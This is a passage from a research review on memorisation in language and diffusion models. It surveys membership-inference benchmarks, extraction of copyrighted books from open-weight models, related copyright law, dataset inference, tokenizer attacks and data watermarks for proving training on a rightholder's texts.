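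Pu and colleagues point out that the image experiments used at most 2,000 pictures from a collection with little variety, and consider their own setting more realistic. Scale may well matter, but their measure could also explain part of the difference. If a training set of the same size covers more classes, it will tend to contain fewer shapes similar to any held-out shape, so the held-out shape's nearest training shape will be further away. The generated shapes would then look more like copies, even if their distances to their nearest training shapes had not changed.

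A theory of local coverage offers another way to understand the conflict. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, consider an idealised model with unlimited capacity. Let p be the probability that a random example falls within a certain distance of a given point, and let P be the number of training examples. Then

probability of no training example nearby = (1 − p)^P ≈ e^(−P × p)

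If each of a million training examples has probability p = 10⁻⁵ of falling near a given point, the expected number nearby is ten, and the model can blend them into something new. If p = 10⁻⁷, there is a 90% chance that none fall nearby, and anything the model generates there will tend to reproduce an isolated training example.

Merger and Goldt tested this on CIFAR-10 and found that a single model copied isolated images more often than those in dense regions. As the training set grew, copying disappeared first in the dense regions. Memorisation was also greater in classes with more varied images. These results agree with Feldman's argument about rare examples and with Morris and colleagues' finding that a Japanese sequence stood out in their mostly English data.

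Local coverage fits the 3D results, since going from 16 to 100 classes cuts the average number of examples per class to about a sixth. It does not explain the earlier image results, where more classes should also have left images more isolated. Limited capacity may explain those, because a model trained on a small dataset can store fewer of its images when they have less in common. Variety could therefore reduce copying while a model can store most of its data, and increase it once storing helps only with isolated examples. This would reconcile the experiments, but none of them tested it.

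### The missing experiment for language models

A literature search found no language-model study that varied corpus diversity at a fixed number of tokens and measured membership inference. The closest evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence follows one of several hidden rules, and the model can either recognise a rule from its training or work out the rule from the sequence. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that, across several such tasks, models consistently shifted from memorising the training rules to generalising as the number of rules increased.

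Memorisation can also become partial before it stops as the number of training rules grows. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), models trained on more than about 256 rules memorised only some of them. Extrapolating the trend suggests that beyond roughly 5,000 rules they would memorise none. An average over all the rules would hide the difference between memorised and unmemorised rules.

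However, the number of rules may not be the cause, because in most such experiments adding rules also reduces the training data for each one. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates the two effects for a set of less common rules. When these rules shared a fixed 10% of the data, increasing their number moved the model from memorising to generalising. When each rule kept the same share of the data, the model continued to memorise at every number tested, up to 256. An experiment on the variety of documents must therefore also control how often each text appears, or it will measure the effect of repetition.

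A model may also need longer to learn a fact that appears in varied contexts. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small transformers on 100 artificial facts, each a pair of tokens inserted into sequences from ten templates. They varied the number of templates each fact appeared in from one to nine, but kept its number of appearances about the same. With more variety, models took longer to learn to recall the facts in the training contexts, though all of them eventually did so perfectly.

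Models often struggled to recall facts in new contexts when those facts had appeared in only one or two templates, however long training lasted. Models trained with intermediate variety did best after about 3,000 steps, but those trained with the most variety had caught up by 16,000 steps. This suggests that variety could weaken the trace of particular wording early in training and still help the model learn the facts. Behnia and colleagues measured recall, not membership, and trained their models on each fact many times, so the result may not hold for a document that a large model processes once.

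## What released models reveal about ordinary and famous texts

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly chose which texts a model trained on. With a released model, they have to take the corpus as the developer left it. The texts in it were not randomly selected, and a famous text differs from an obscure one in much more than its number of copies. The evidence also at first seems to conflict, because membership tests on ordinary texts in released models mostly do little better than guessing, yet researchers have made one such model reproduce a whole novel almost word for word.

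### Near-chance results on Pythia

The standard early evaluation is that of Duan and colleagues, from 2024. They attacked Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose developers trained them on a public collection called the Pile. It has a separate test set, so its training texts can serve as members and its test texts as non-members. Duan and colleagues cut each text to at most 200 words and tried five attacks: plain loss, compressed size, Min-K%, the neighbourhood score, and the reference score with a 3-billion-parameter model from another developer. Against the largest Pythia model they found the following:

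| Source of the texts | AUC, loss | AUC, best of the five attacks | Average overlap of non-members with the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 32.5% |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.555 | 39.3% |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 0.506 | 0.559 | 41.0% |
| DeepMind Mathematics (exercises) | 0.485 | 0.512 | 72.8% |
| GitHub (computer code) | 0.678 | 0.690 | 76.9% |

No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub. The reference score usually did best, and it did slightly better against larger models. On a sample from the whole Pile, its AUC rose from 0.511 for the model with 160 million parameters to 0.558 for the one with 12 billion.

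Duan and colleagues studied the effect of the amount of training data by attacking checkpoints saved during a single pass through it. At each checkpoint they took members from the latest 100 steps, so all members were equally recent. Attack success started near chance, rose sharply over the next few thousand steps and then gradually declined, although the 2.8-billion-parameter model stayed near chance throughout. Hayes and colleagues later found a similar rise and fall across separately trained models. The growing amount of data may not be the only reason for the decline in the Pythia runs. The learning rate was also falling for most of training, so the recent members at a late checkpoint had moved the parameters less.

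The last column of the table gives the share of a non-member's seven-word sequences that also occur in the training data. Duan and colleagues argue that this shared wording makes members and non-members harder to distinguish. When they kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, the AUC of plain loss rose from 0.516 to 0.666 on Wikipedia and from 0.506 to 0.780 on PubMed Central. But this selection favours unusual texts, which a model predicts less well than typical ones even if it trained on neither. Duan and colleagues warn against using this method to build a benchmark. Overlap also does not explain the differences between sources, since GitHub has both the highest overlap and the highest AUC.

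### High scores that came from dates

Earlier evaluations had reported much better detection. Shi and colleagues, who proposed Min-K%, tested it on their own dataset, WikiMIA. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. The labels are therefore fairly reliable for any model trained in between, but every non-member is at least six years newer than every member.

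Duan and colleagues measured how much a difference in dates between members and non-members can affect detection results. They kept the same Wikipedia members, which came from before March 2020, and replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The AUC of the reference score against the largest Pythia model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The newer articles shared only 13.9% of their seven-word sequences with the training data.

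Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, went further and built classifiers that never query the model under attack. One finds the latest date mentioned in a text and answers "member" if that date is early enough. Others learn which words are more common among members, using part of the dataset, and then classify the rest. On eight published datasets, these classifiers beat the best attacks that did use a model. Five of the eight were:

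| Dataset | Measure | Best reported attack | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one later month | members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
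| arXiv, two adjacent months | members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Dates alone identified 52.3% of the WikiMIA members. Narrowing the time gap to a month reduced the problem but did not remove it. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's papers to contain either "GPT-4" or a label used for submissions to a conference with a March deadline.

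Das and colleagues conclude that these evaluations don't show whether the models reveal which texts they were trained on. The attacks may have detected some real traces, but a result that word counts can beat is not evidence of them. The same mistake could mislead a novelist in a dispute over whether a model was trained on her book. If she sets her threshold using novels published after the model's training, her own older novel may pass it only because of its age.

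### Benchmarks with closer controls

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the order of training to separate members from non-members. For a model saved at a checkpoint during training, the texts already used are members and the texts used later are non-members. Developers usually shuffle the corpus before training, so the two groups are similar on average, including in date.

They also explain why even a separate test set can be unsafe. If researchers split the data and then remove test texts that duplicate training texts, they change the test set but not the training set. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Meeus and others that a word-count classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some parts of Duan and colleagues' benchmark. Such a shift may explain some of the high score on GitHub.

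With the split by checkpoint, word-based classifiers did no better than chance, as they should, and the attacks did no better either. Six attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and five had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.521 on OLMo 7B, an earlier model from Ai2.

Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, which gives each of these AUCs a standard error of about 0.013, too large to distinguish an AUC of 0.51 or 0.52 from guessing. They also did not test the reference score, which had worked best for Duan and colleagues. The results are good evidence that reference-free attacks are useless against the average pretraining text, but they don't rule out that such a text leaves a faint trace in the model.

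*OLMo-Detect*, the benchmark for OLMo 2, extends the comparison to models with up to 32 billion parameters and to later stages of training. It matches members and non-members on length and vocabulary, and on date and quality where possible. It tests 15 attacks that need no labelled examples. The best was the compressed-size score, one of the oldest, with an average AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 across all 15. On texts from the first stage of training, the average across all 15 was only 0.55. Larger models were easier to attack, with the average rising from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion, but it was only slightly higher, at 0.61, for 32 billion.

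Purpose-built maths problems were easier to detect than other data. The eight most effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.86 on three sets of these problems, compared with 0.59 on other data. Maths text from web pages and forums was no easier to detect than other text. Exact repetition does not explain the difference, because the ordinary web pages in the benchmark occurred nine times each, whereas the problems in one of the three sets occurred only 1.5 times on average. But an exact count would miss reworded versions of a problem, which are common in maths training data. The members may also have been easier problems than the non-members, since the benchmark does not match the two groups in difficulty.

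OLMo-Detect then dropped its matching and drew the members at random from the same sources. On maths text from the web, this raised the AUC of plain loss by 0.29 and lowered that of the compressed-size score by 0.31. The largest change for any attack was 0.42. A mismatch between members and non-members can therefore hide a real trace or create a false one, so even a poor score on an unmatched dataset is hard to interpret.

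### Counting copies in two public corpora

A benchmark that labels texts only as members or non-members of the training data cannot show how many copies of a text are needed before it can be detected. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) used exact counts instead. The developers of OLMo 2 and Pythia publish their pretraining corpora, and a public search index gives the number of times any phrase occurs in each.

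Nik Khah took sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six classic novels, among them *Moby Dick* and *Dracula*. Most of the non-members were the same kind of sentence with one word changed to a near-synonym, such as "house" to "cottage", after a search had confirmed that the altered sentence did not occur in OLMo 2's corpus. For comparison, there were also twelve famous lines, including openings of novels and the Gettysburg Address. Plain loss under OLMo 2 1B gave these results:

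| Members | Copies in the corpus | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-book sentences | 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| Mid-book sentences | 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| Mid-book sentences | 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines | median 1,192 | 0.83 |

Detection did not improve between 1 and 999 copies, and the apparent decline is within statistical noise. The figure for famous lines comes from only twelve members and ten non-members, and its 95% interval is 0.65 to 0.98.

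Even the modest scores for ordinary sentences probably reflect little memorisation. In more than 90% of pairs, the original sentence had a lower loss than its altered version, typically by about 0.4 nats per token. In the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, this gap was similar whether the original had occurred a few times or hundreds of times. The original probably had a lower loss because an author's own word usually fits a sentence better than a synonym does. The choice of non-members also affected the result for the famous lines. When Nik Khah compared the same twelve lines with newly written modern sentences, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94.

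Comparing each sentence with itself avoids these differences in wording. For 747 sentences, Nik Khah calculated

loss difference = loss under OLMo 2 − loss under Pythia

copy difference = log(copies in OLMo 2's corpus + 1) − log(copies in the Pile + 1)

If copies leave a trace, a sentence that is relatively more common in OLMo 2's corpus should have a relatively lower loss under OLMo 2, so the difference in copies should correlate negatively with the difference in loss. Among sentences from the same book, the rank correlation was −0.084 for models with about 7 billion parameters, where −1 would be a perfect relation. The number of copies therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation (the correlation squared is 0.007). For models with 12 and 13 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.065, which chance could explain (p = 0.067).

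Across books, the correlation was far stronger, at −0.94 for the smaller pair of models. But that figure comes from six points, one for each novel, and one family of models may predict Melville's style better than the other does for reasons unrelated to copies.

Nik Khah calls the two sets of results a pincer. At ordinary copy counts, the two corpora differ enough to isolate the effect of exposure, but that effect is faint. Above roughly a thousand copies, the signal is strong, but the lines are famous and all twelve were more common in OLMo 2's corpus than in the Pile, so comparing the corpora cannot separate exposure from whatever else comes with fame.

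Fame interferes more with measuring the effect of one copy than with deciding whether a model trained on a line at all. Some of fame's effect comes from further exposure through misquotations, parodies and discussions, which an exact count leaves out. The famous lines also show some evidence of memorisation. The gap between each line and its altered version grew from 0.55 nats per token at 1 billion parameters to 0.79 at 7 billion and 0.93 at 13 billion, although the lines were equally famous for every model.

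The within-book correlation probably understates the effect of exposure. Most copies of a novel contain all of its sentences, so a model should have seen any two sentences from the middle of *Dracula* about equally often. Their exact counts may differ mainly because editions vary in punctuation and line breaks, and a slightly altered copy can have almost as much effect as an exact one. Much of the variation in the counts would then be noise, which pulls the correlation towards zero.

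The flat results up to 999 copies also look less surprising when compared with Hubble's results for planted texts. OLMo 2 1B was trained on about eight times as many tokens as Hubble's larger corpus contains. If only relative frequency mattered, 1,000 copies in OLMo 2's corpus would correspond to about 125 in Hubble's. In Hubble's smaller model, detection of book passages rose from little better than chance at 16 copies to nearly perfect at 256. The scores of 0.57 for sentences with hundreds of copies and 0.83 for the famous lines fit this range well, though this may be partly coincidence, because Nik Khah's sentences were much shorter.

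### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Extraction is a far more demanding test than a shift in loss, but it does not require comparison with other texts of similar difficulty. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied it to 200 books and 14 models. All the books come from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used. The researchers selected half of the sample at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta.

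For each book and model, Cooper and colleagues repeated the same steps from beginning to end:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens, and use the first 50 as a prompt.
2. Calculate the probability p that the model would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. This requires only the model's token probabilities, not repeated sampling.
3. Count the continuation as extractable if p is at least 0.1%.
4. Move forward ten characters and start again.

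The result for the whole book is its coverage, the share of its characters that fall within at least one extractable continuation.

A threshold of 0.1% is very hard to reach by chance. To pass it, a model must give the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 87% over fifty consecutive tokens. That is a loss of 0.14 nats per token, compared with the typical value of 3 nats used in earlier examples.

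Cooper and colleagues checked this with books the models could not have memorised in full. For novels published in 2025, after Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, no continuation came within ten orders of magnitude of the threshold, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole in-copyright books. From one essay collection, it could reproduce only widely copied material, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

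For most books, most models could reproduce almost nothing. The exceptions were dramatic, as a comparison of two novels shows. The columns give coverage at three thresholds stricter than 0.1%:

| Book | Model | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
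| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 1 65B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Pythia 12B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The developers of all three models trained them on Books3, which contains both novels. *Sandman Slim* was therefore in the training data for all three, but a test based on extraction would miss almost all of it. Its author, Richard Kadrey, is a plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta.

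Many books fell between these extremes. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, two models of similar size from other developers. Prompt length can matter as much as the choice of model. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A low figure can therefore mean that the prompts were too short to extract what the model had stored.

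Cooper and colleagues recovered the first *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with its opening characters, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, a deterministic method that keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one. They fed the output back as the next prompt, and inserted the chapter headings because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The result scored 0.992 out of 1 for similarity to the book, and most differences were in formatting or American spelling.

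### Why averages miss these books

The average extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B was about 0.6% over random passages from Books3. This average is a poor guide to any particular book, which is what lawyers usually ask about. It would be the same if one book in 200 had a rate of 100% and all the others had 0.1%.

The storage bound allows such cases because it also limits only an average. A 100,000-token novel would take up less than two millionths of the capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model.

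Popularity is the most plausible reason some books stand out, because websites reproduce and quote popular books many times. The seven largest models all memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*, which contain quotations that are common online. Even a long match therefore shows only that a developer trained on those words, which may have come from a website that quoted the book rather than from a copy of it.

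The comparison between versions of Llama also suggests that a larger corpus does not always protect its documents. Meta trained the first 65-billion-parameter Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, yet the newer model memorised far more of *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues found the same tendency across books and model sizes. The larger corpus may have contained more copies of popular books, whereas Hubble held the number of copies fixed. A developer may also repeat material it considers high quality. Other changes in training may have contributed too. Meta has not published the corpora, so nobody outside the company can count the copies.

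Cooper and colleagues' evidence is compatible with the near-chance scores on membership benchmarks, because those benchmarks mostly sample ordinary texts and many test smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B memorised far less than the 70-billion-parameter version, and Pythia 12B had almost no extractable text from *Harry Potter*. A few passages that a model could reproduce would hardly change a benchmark's AUC.

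### Why copyright law may turn on ease of extraction

Whether a model contains a copy of a book is a separate legal question from whether its developer copied the book for training. Developers in the training cases generally concede that their datasets contained copies and argue that the copying was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. If the model is itself a copy, then creating it was further copying, and so is every download of it, even if no user ever prompts it to reproduce the book. Cooper and colleagues note that American courts can award up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each infringed work and could order the destruction of infringing models.

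Two European courts reached opposite results in November 2025 on whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. A court in Munich found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. The High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), no American court has yet decided the question. The US Copyright Office considers whatever a model's weights contain to be a fixed copy, because the weights themselves are fixed in a tangible medium, but it cites no supporting case.

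A model's weights assign a probability to every possible text rather than storing each book as a separate file. A separate procedure then chooses the output, often at random, so the same prompt may produce a passage from a book one time and different text the next. In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), Lemley is unsure whether such a model contains a copy of the book or only instructions for making one on request. Copyright law has not previously had to address whether information that may or may not produce a work is a copy of it.

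Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law but an unsatisfying policy, and they suggest legal changes. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits, though according to the article he had no clients as of July 2026.

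Under such a test, a statistical trace would not be enough to show that a model contains a copy. A membership test could still help an author prove that a developer had trained on her book, if the developer denied it. But to show that the model itself is a copy, she would need evidence about her own book and that particular model. Cooper and colleagues argue that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because the amount a model has memorised can differ greatly even between books by the same author.

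The functional test would give fairly clear answers for the two novels in the table. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the first few characters of its text, and almost none of *Sandman Slim*. *Beloved* would be much harder to judge. Most of it can be extracted in short pieces, but only by someone who already has the book and can supply 800 tokens of it at a time. A court would have to decide whether that counts as straightforward.

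## Tests on whole collections of documents

A newspaper that suspects a developer of training on its archive can test whether the archive as a whole was in the training data, which is much easier than showing which articles the developer used. At a 1% false-positive rate, Banaei and colleagues identified only 3.8% of single documents, but the same scores almost perfectly separated groups of 20 training documents from groups of 20 others.

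### How averaging reduces the noise

Suppose that training raises a document's score by δ on average, and that scores vary between documents with a standard deviation of σ. If a claimant averages the scores of m documents, the average for members is still δ higher than for non-members. The noise partly cancels. The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of m scores has a variance of mσ², and dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m²:

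variance of the average = mσ² / m² = σ² / m

The standard deviation of the average is therefore σ/√m. Measured in standard deviations, the separation between members and non-members grows with the square root of the number of documents. If the averages follow normal curves,

AUC for m documents = Φ(√m × δ / (√2 × σ))

For one exposure in the OLMo 2 experiment, δ was 0.0221 nats per token and σ was about 0.03. Banaei and colleagues drew random groups of inserted and held-out documents and compared their mean scores, which allows a check of the formula:

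| Documents in each group | Predicted AUC | Measured AUC | Predicted share of member groups caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.767 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.950 | 0.949 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 83% |

The formula predicts poorly for single documents, probably because a few extreme scores inflate σ without changing the ranking of the rest. Averages of many scores are closer to normally distributed, and the formula is almost exact for 10 and 20 documents.

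The rule assumes that the noise is independent, but passages from one novel share a style and a subject, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, m scores are equivalent to only m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred passages are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more passages never raises that number above ten.

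### How many documents a claimant needs

With matched pairs, the claimant tests whether the average difference within pairs is above zero. The standardised effect d is the mean difference divided by its standard deviation across pairs, or 0.0221 / 0.0309 ≈ 0.71. If the developer did train on the collection, the average over n pairs lies about √n × d standard errors above zero. A one-sided test at the 5% level reports training when the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, so the chance of detecting real training, called the power, is

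power = Φ(√n × d − 1.645)

Since Φ(0.842) is 0.80, a power of 80% requires √n × d to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487, which gives

n = (2.487 / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

The claimant therefore needs 13 pairs. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 pairs from their data, the test detected training in 81% of draws. The requirement rises only to 14 pairs with a reference model trained from another seed, but to 87 with the checkpoint from before the second stage, where d falls to 0.27.

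A claimant testing at the 5% level would wrongly accuse one innocent developer in twenty. By the same formula, lowering that rate to one in a thousand would require 31 pairs. Post-training reduced d to 0.55, so testing the finished assistant at the 5% level would require 21 pairs.

The number of pairs needed is proportional to 1/d², so if a larger corpus cut the average trace to a tenth and left the noise unchanged, the claimant would need about 1,200 pairs instead of 13. A newspaper might have enough articles for this, but a novelist would not have written enough novels. The claimant would also need more pairs if the developer used only part of the collection. If half of the documents were in the training data, the average effect would be half as large and the test would need about 50 pairs.

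### Why more documents do not remove a bias

Averaging reduces random noise but leaves any systematic difference between the two groups intact. Banaei and colleagues compared collections of 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which either model had trained on. The test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

Domain shift caused the error, because unused papers had gained 0.0355 nats per token more than unused posts. If scores have standard deviations of about 0.028 for papers and 0.009 for posts, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 13 is

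√((0.028² + 0.009²) / 13) ≈ 0.008

The gap of 0.0355 is more than four standard errors. With 130 documents on each side, it would be about 14, so a larger collection would make the false accusation look even more certain.

Much smaller mismatches between the claimant's texts and the comparison texts matter when the collection is large. Suppose the claimant's texts would score 0.002 nats per token higher than the comparison texts even if the model had not been trained on them. This difference would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 8% with 13 matched pairs, and to 50% with about 650. A claimant looking for a very faint trace therefore needs both more documents and more closely matched groups.

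### Dataset inference

The standard method for language models comes from Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*. The claimant supplies a suspect set, such as published chapters, and a private validation set from the same distribution, such as unpublished drafts. A trusted third party with access to the model's loss then runs the test:

1. Split both sets into parts A and B.
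2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in part A, including variants of loss, Min-K%, compressed size and comparisons with altered copies.
3. Fit a linear regression that uses these scores to distinguish suspect from validation texts.
4. Apply the fitted formula to part B, and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like members on average.

The method uses a regression because no single score worked on every kind of text. Fitting the regression on part A and testing it on part B keeps accidental differences between the fitted texts from affecting the test result. Real differences in style or subject between the two sets can still affect it, so the method depends on how well the sets match.

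Maini and colleagues tested Pythia models on training and held-out texts from 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the p-value for the largest model was below 0.001 for 19 parts and 0.01 for the other. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. The test worked better on larger models and worse on models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile.

To check for false alarms, they compared held-out texts with other held-out texts. All p-values were at least 0.58, most of them close to 1. Such high values partly reflect how the method combines ten random splits:

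combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀)

The rule combines ten p-values of 0.5 into 0.999, so it makes false alarms rare. But the result also depended on how the researchers treated extreme scores. Three of their six treatments produced at least one false alarm at their threshold of 0.1. Anyone who uses the method in a dispute should fix such choices in advance.

### From sentences to collections

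A p-value for one collection does not give the error rate over many collections. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, adapted the method to measure AUC for texts of different lengths. They split each document into "paragraphs" of at most 2,048 tokens, to fit the model's context window, and combined ten scores for each paragraph with a linear formula. They fitted the formula on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, then compared each document or collection with further known non-members.

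The table gives their results for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The last column applies the square-root rule to 500 independent paragraphs, one from each document:

| Source | Sentence | Paragraph | Document | 500 documents | Predicted for 500 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.501 | 0.528 | 0.697 | 0.943 | 0.94 |
| Wikipedia | 0.507 | 0.523 | 0.560 | 0.844 | 0.90 |
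| Hacker News | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.513 | 0.709 | 0.73 |

The rule explains most of the improvement. Long papers contain several paragraphs each, so this agreement suggests that extra paragraphs from the same paper added little to a collection test. The agreement may be partly luck, because another table in the study gives an AUC of 0.557 for the arXiv paragraphs, and with that value the rule would predict almost perfect detection.

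Aggregation did not help everywhere. With 500 documents, the AUC was 0.497 for computer code from GitHub and 0.55 for general web pages. Puerto and colleagues conclude that aggregation is worthwhile only when the AUC for paragraphs exceeds about 0.51. This is better understood as a practical limit than a fixed boundary. Under the square-root rule, reaching an AUC of 0.95 takes about 480 independent paragraphs with an AUC of 0.53 each, or about 4,300 with an AUC of 0.51 each.

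The collection AUC also varied greatly between repetitions, with a standard deviation over five random seeds of 0.13 for Wikipedia and 0.34 for Hacker News. The Pile has too few held-out documents to form many separate collections of 500, so the researchers drew 1,000 overlapping collections from the same pool. If the documents in that pool are unusually easy to predict, all the collections share the error. This probably explains much of the variation, and it means that a single audit could give a wrong result that appears statistically certain.

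Detection was far better for data used in later training. Puerto and colleagues trained a smaller Pythia model for four more passes on Wikipedia pages, and a test using 500 pages then had an AUC of 0.997. Before this extra training, the AUC was only about 0.65 for the model's original Wikipedia data. For a model fine-tuned to answer questions with step-by-step reasoning, the AUC was 0.793 for one question and 0.993 for a set of 20.

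### Testing the tokeniser instead of the model

All these methods need token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. But companies often publish their tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, so that customers can check what they are charged for. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a tokeniser reveals which websites its developer used.

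Developers usually build a tokeniser by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. A string that is common on one website and rare elsewhere may therefore enter the vocabulary only if the developer included that site in the tokeniser's training data. For example, OpenAI's tokenisers contain the token "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data.

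Tong and colleagues took 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites and trained tokenisers on a random half of the sites. To test whether a site was in the training data, the attacker trained 96 more tokenisers on random selections of sites, some with that site and some without it, and identified the tokens that appeared only when the site was present or only when it was absent. The more of the site's distinctive tokens the target tokeniser contained, the higher the site's score. The method is similar to LiRA, but training all 96 tokenisers took just over two hours.

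With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the test had an AUC of 0.771 and caught 35% of member sites at a 1% false-positive rate. It worked better on larger sites because they supply more distinctive strings:

| Pages from the website | AUC | Sites caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 400 | 0.747 | 29% |
| 400 to 799 | 0.808 | 44% |
| 800 to 1,199 | 0.882 | 63% |

Larger vocabularies also made detection easier. With a smaller vocabulary of 80,000 tokens, the AUC was only 0.693. Developers can make detection harder by deleting tokens that occur rarely in the training data. Removing those with fewer than 64 occurrences lowered the AUC from 0.771 to 0.717 but made tokenisation slightly less efficient.

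Tong and colleagues could not check their method on commercial tokenisers, because nobody outside the companies knows the training data. Small sites would probably be harder to detect in a much larger corpus, because a string must occur more often to enter a vocabulary of the same size. Some developers use another company's tokeniser, and testing it gives no information about their own corpus.

### Random marks placed before publication

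A claimant who plans ahead can create her own non-members. She draws a string at random from N possible strings, hides it in her documents, and publishes them. Once a model is released, she computes its loss on all N strings. She reports that the model was trained on her documents if the published string is among the k with the lowest loss.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, give a short proof that this test is sound. If the model's training did not depend on her draw, each of the N strings was equally likely to be the one she published, and at most k of them can rank among the lowest k. Therefore

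false-positive rate ≤ k / N

With 10,000 strings and k = 10, the rate is at most 0.1%. The guarantee holds for any model and any corpus, and the claimant needs no reference model.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, measured the strength of such marks by inserting the same random sequence into many documents and training small models for one pass. Marking more documents lowered the loss on the sequence, but the benefit levelled off after about 200 documents because the loss cannot fall below zero. Longer sequences continued to help because the average loss over more random characters varies less between unused sequences, which makes the inserted one easier to distinguish.

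They also tried an invisible mark, which replaces some letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. Unlike random sequences, these marks weakened one another when several rightholders used them, because most of the possible spellings of common words ended up in the corpus.

### How corpus size and deduplication affect the marks

Marks, like other texts, become harder to detect as the corpus grows. Wei, Wang and Jia kept the number of marked documents at 256 and increased the corpus to as many as 12 billion tokens. The mark became harder to detect in a model with 70 million parameters, but its loss hardly changed in one with 410 million. When they enlarged the model and the corpus together, by a factor of up to six, the mark remained strong.

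A larger-scale test used marks that already existed, the hashes in Stack Exchange posts. A hash is a nearly random string computed from a file. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, was trained on a corpus of 341 billion tokens that included these posts. Hashes that occurred more than about 90 times were reliably detectable at a 5% false-positive rate. Some of the longest hashes, with 128 characters, stood out by ten standard deviations after only 12 occurrences. Two others occurred many times but gave weak results, because the copies were concentrated in a single document and so reached the model in few separate batches.

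If only relative frequency mattered, 90 occurrences in BLOOM's corpus would correspond to about 4,000 in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. A large website could include a mark that many times, but most individual authors could not. A long mark could need far fewer occurrences.

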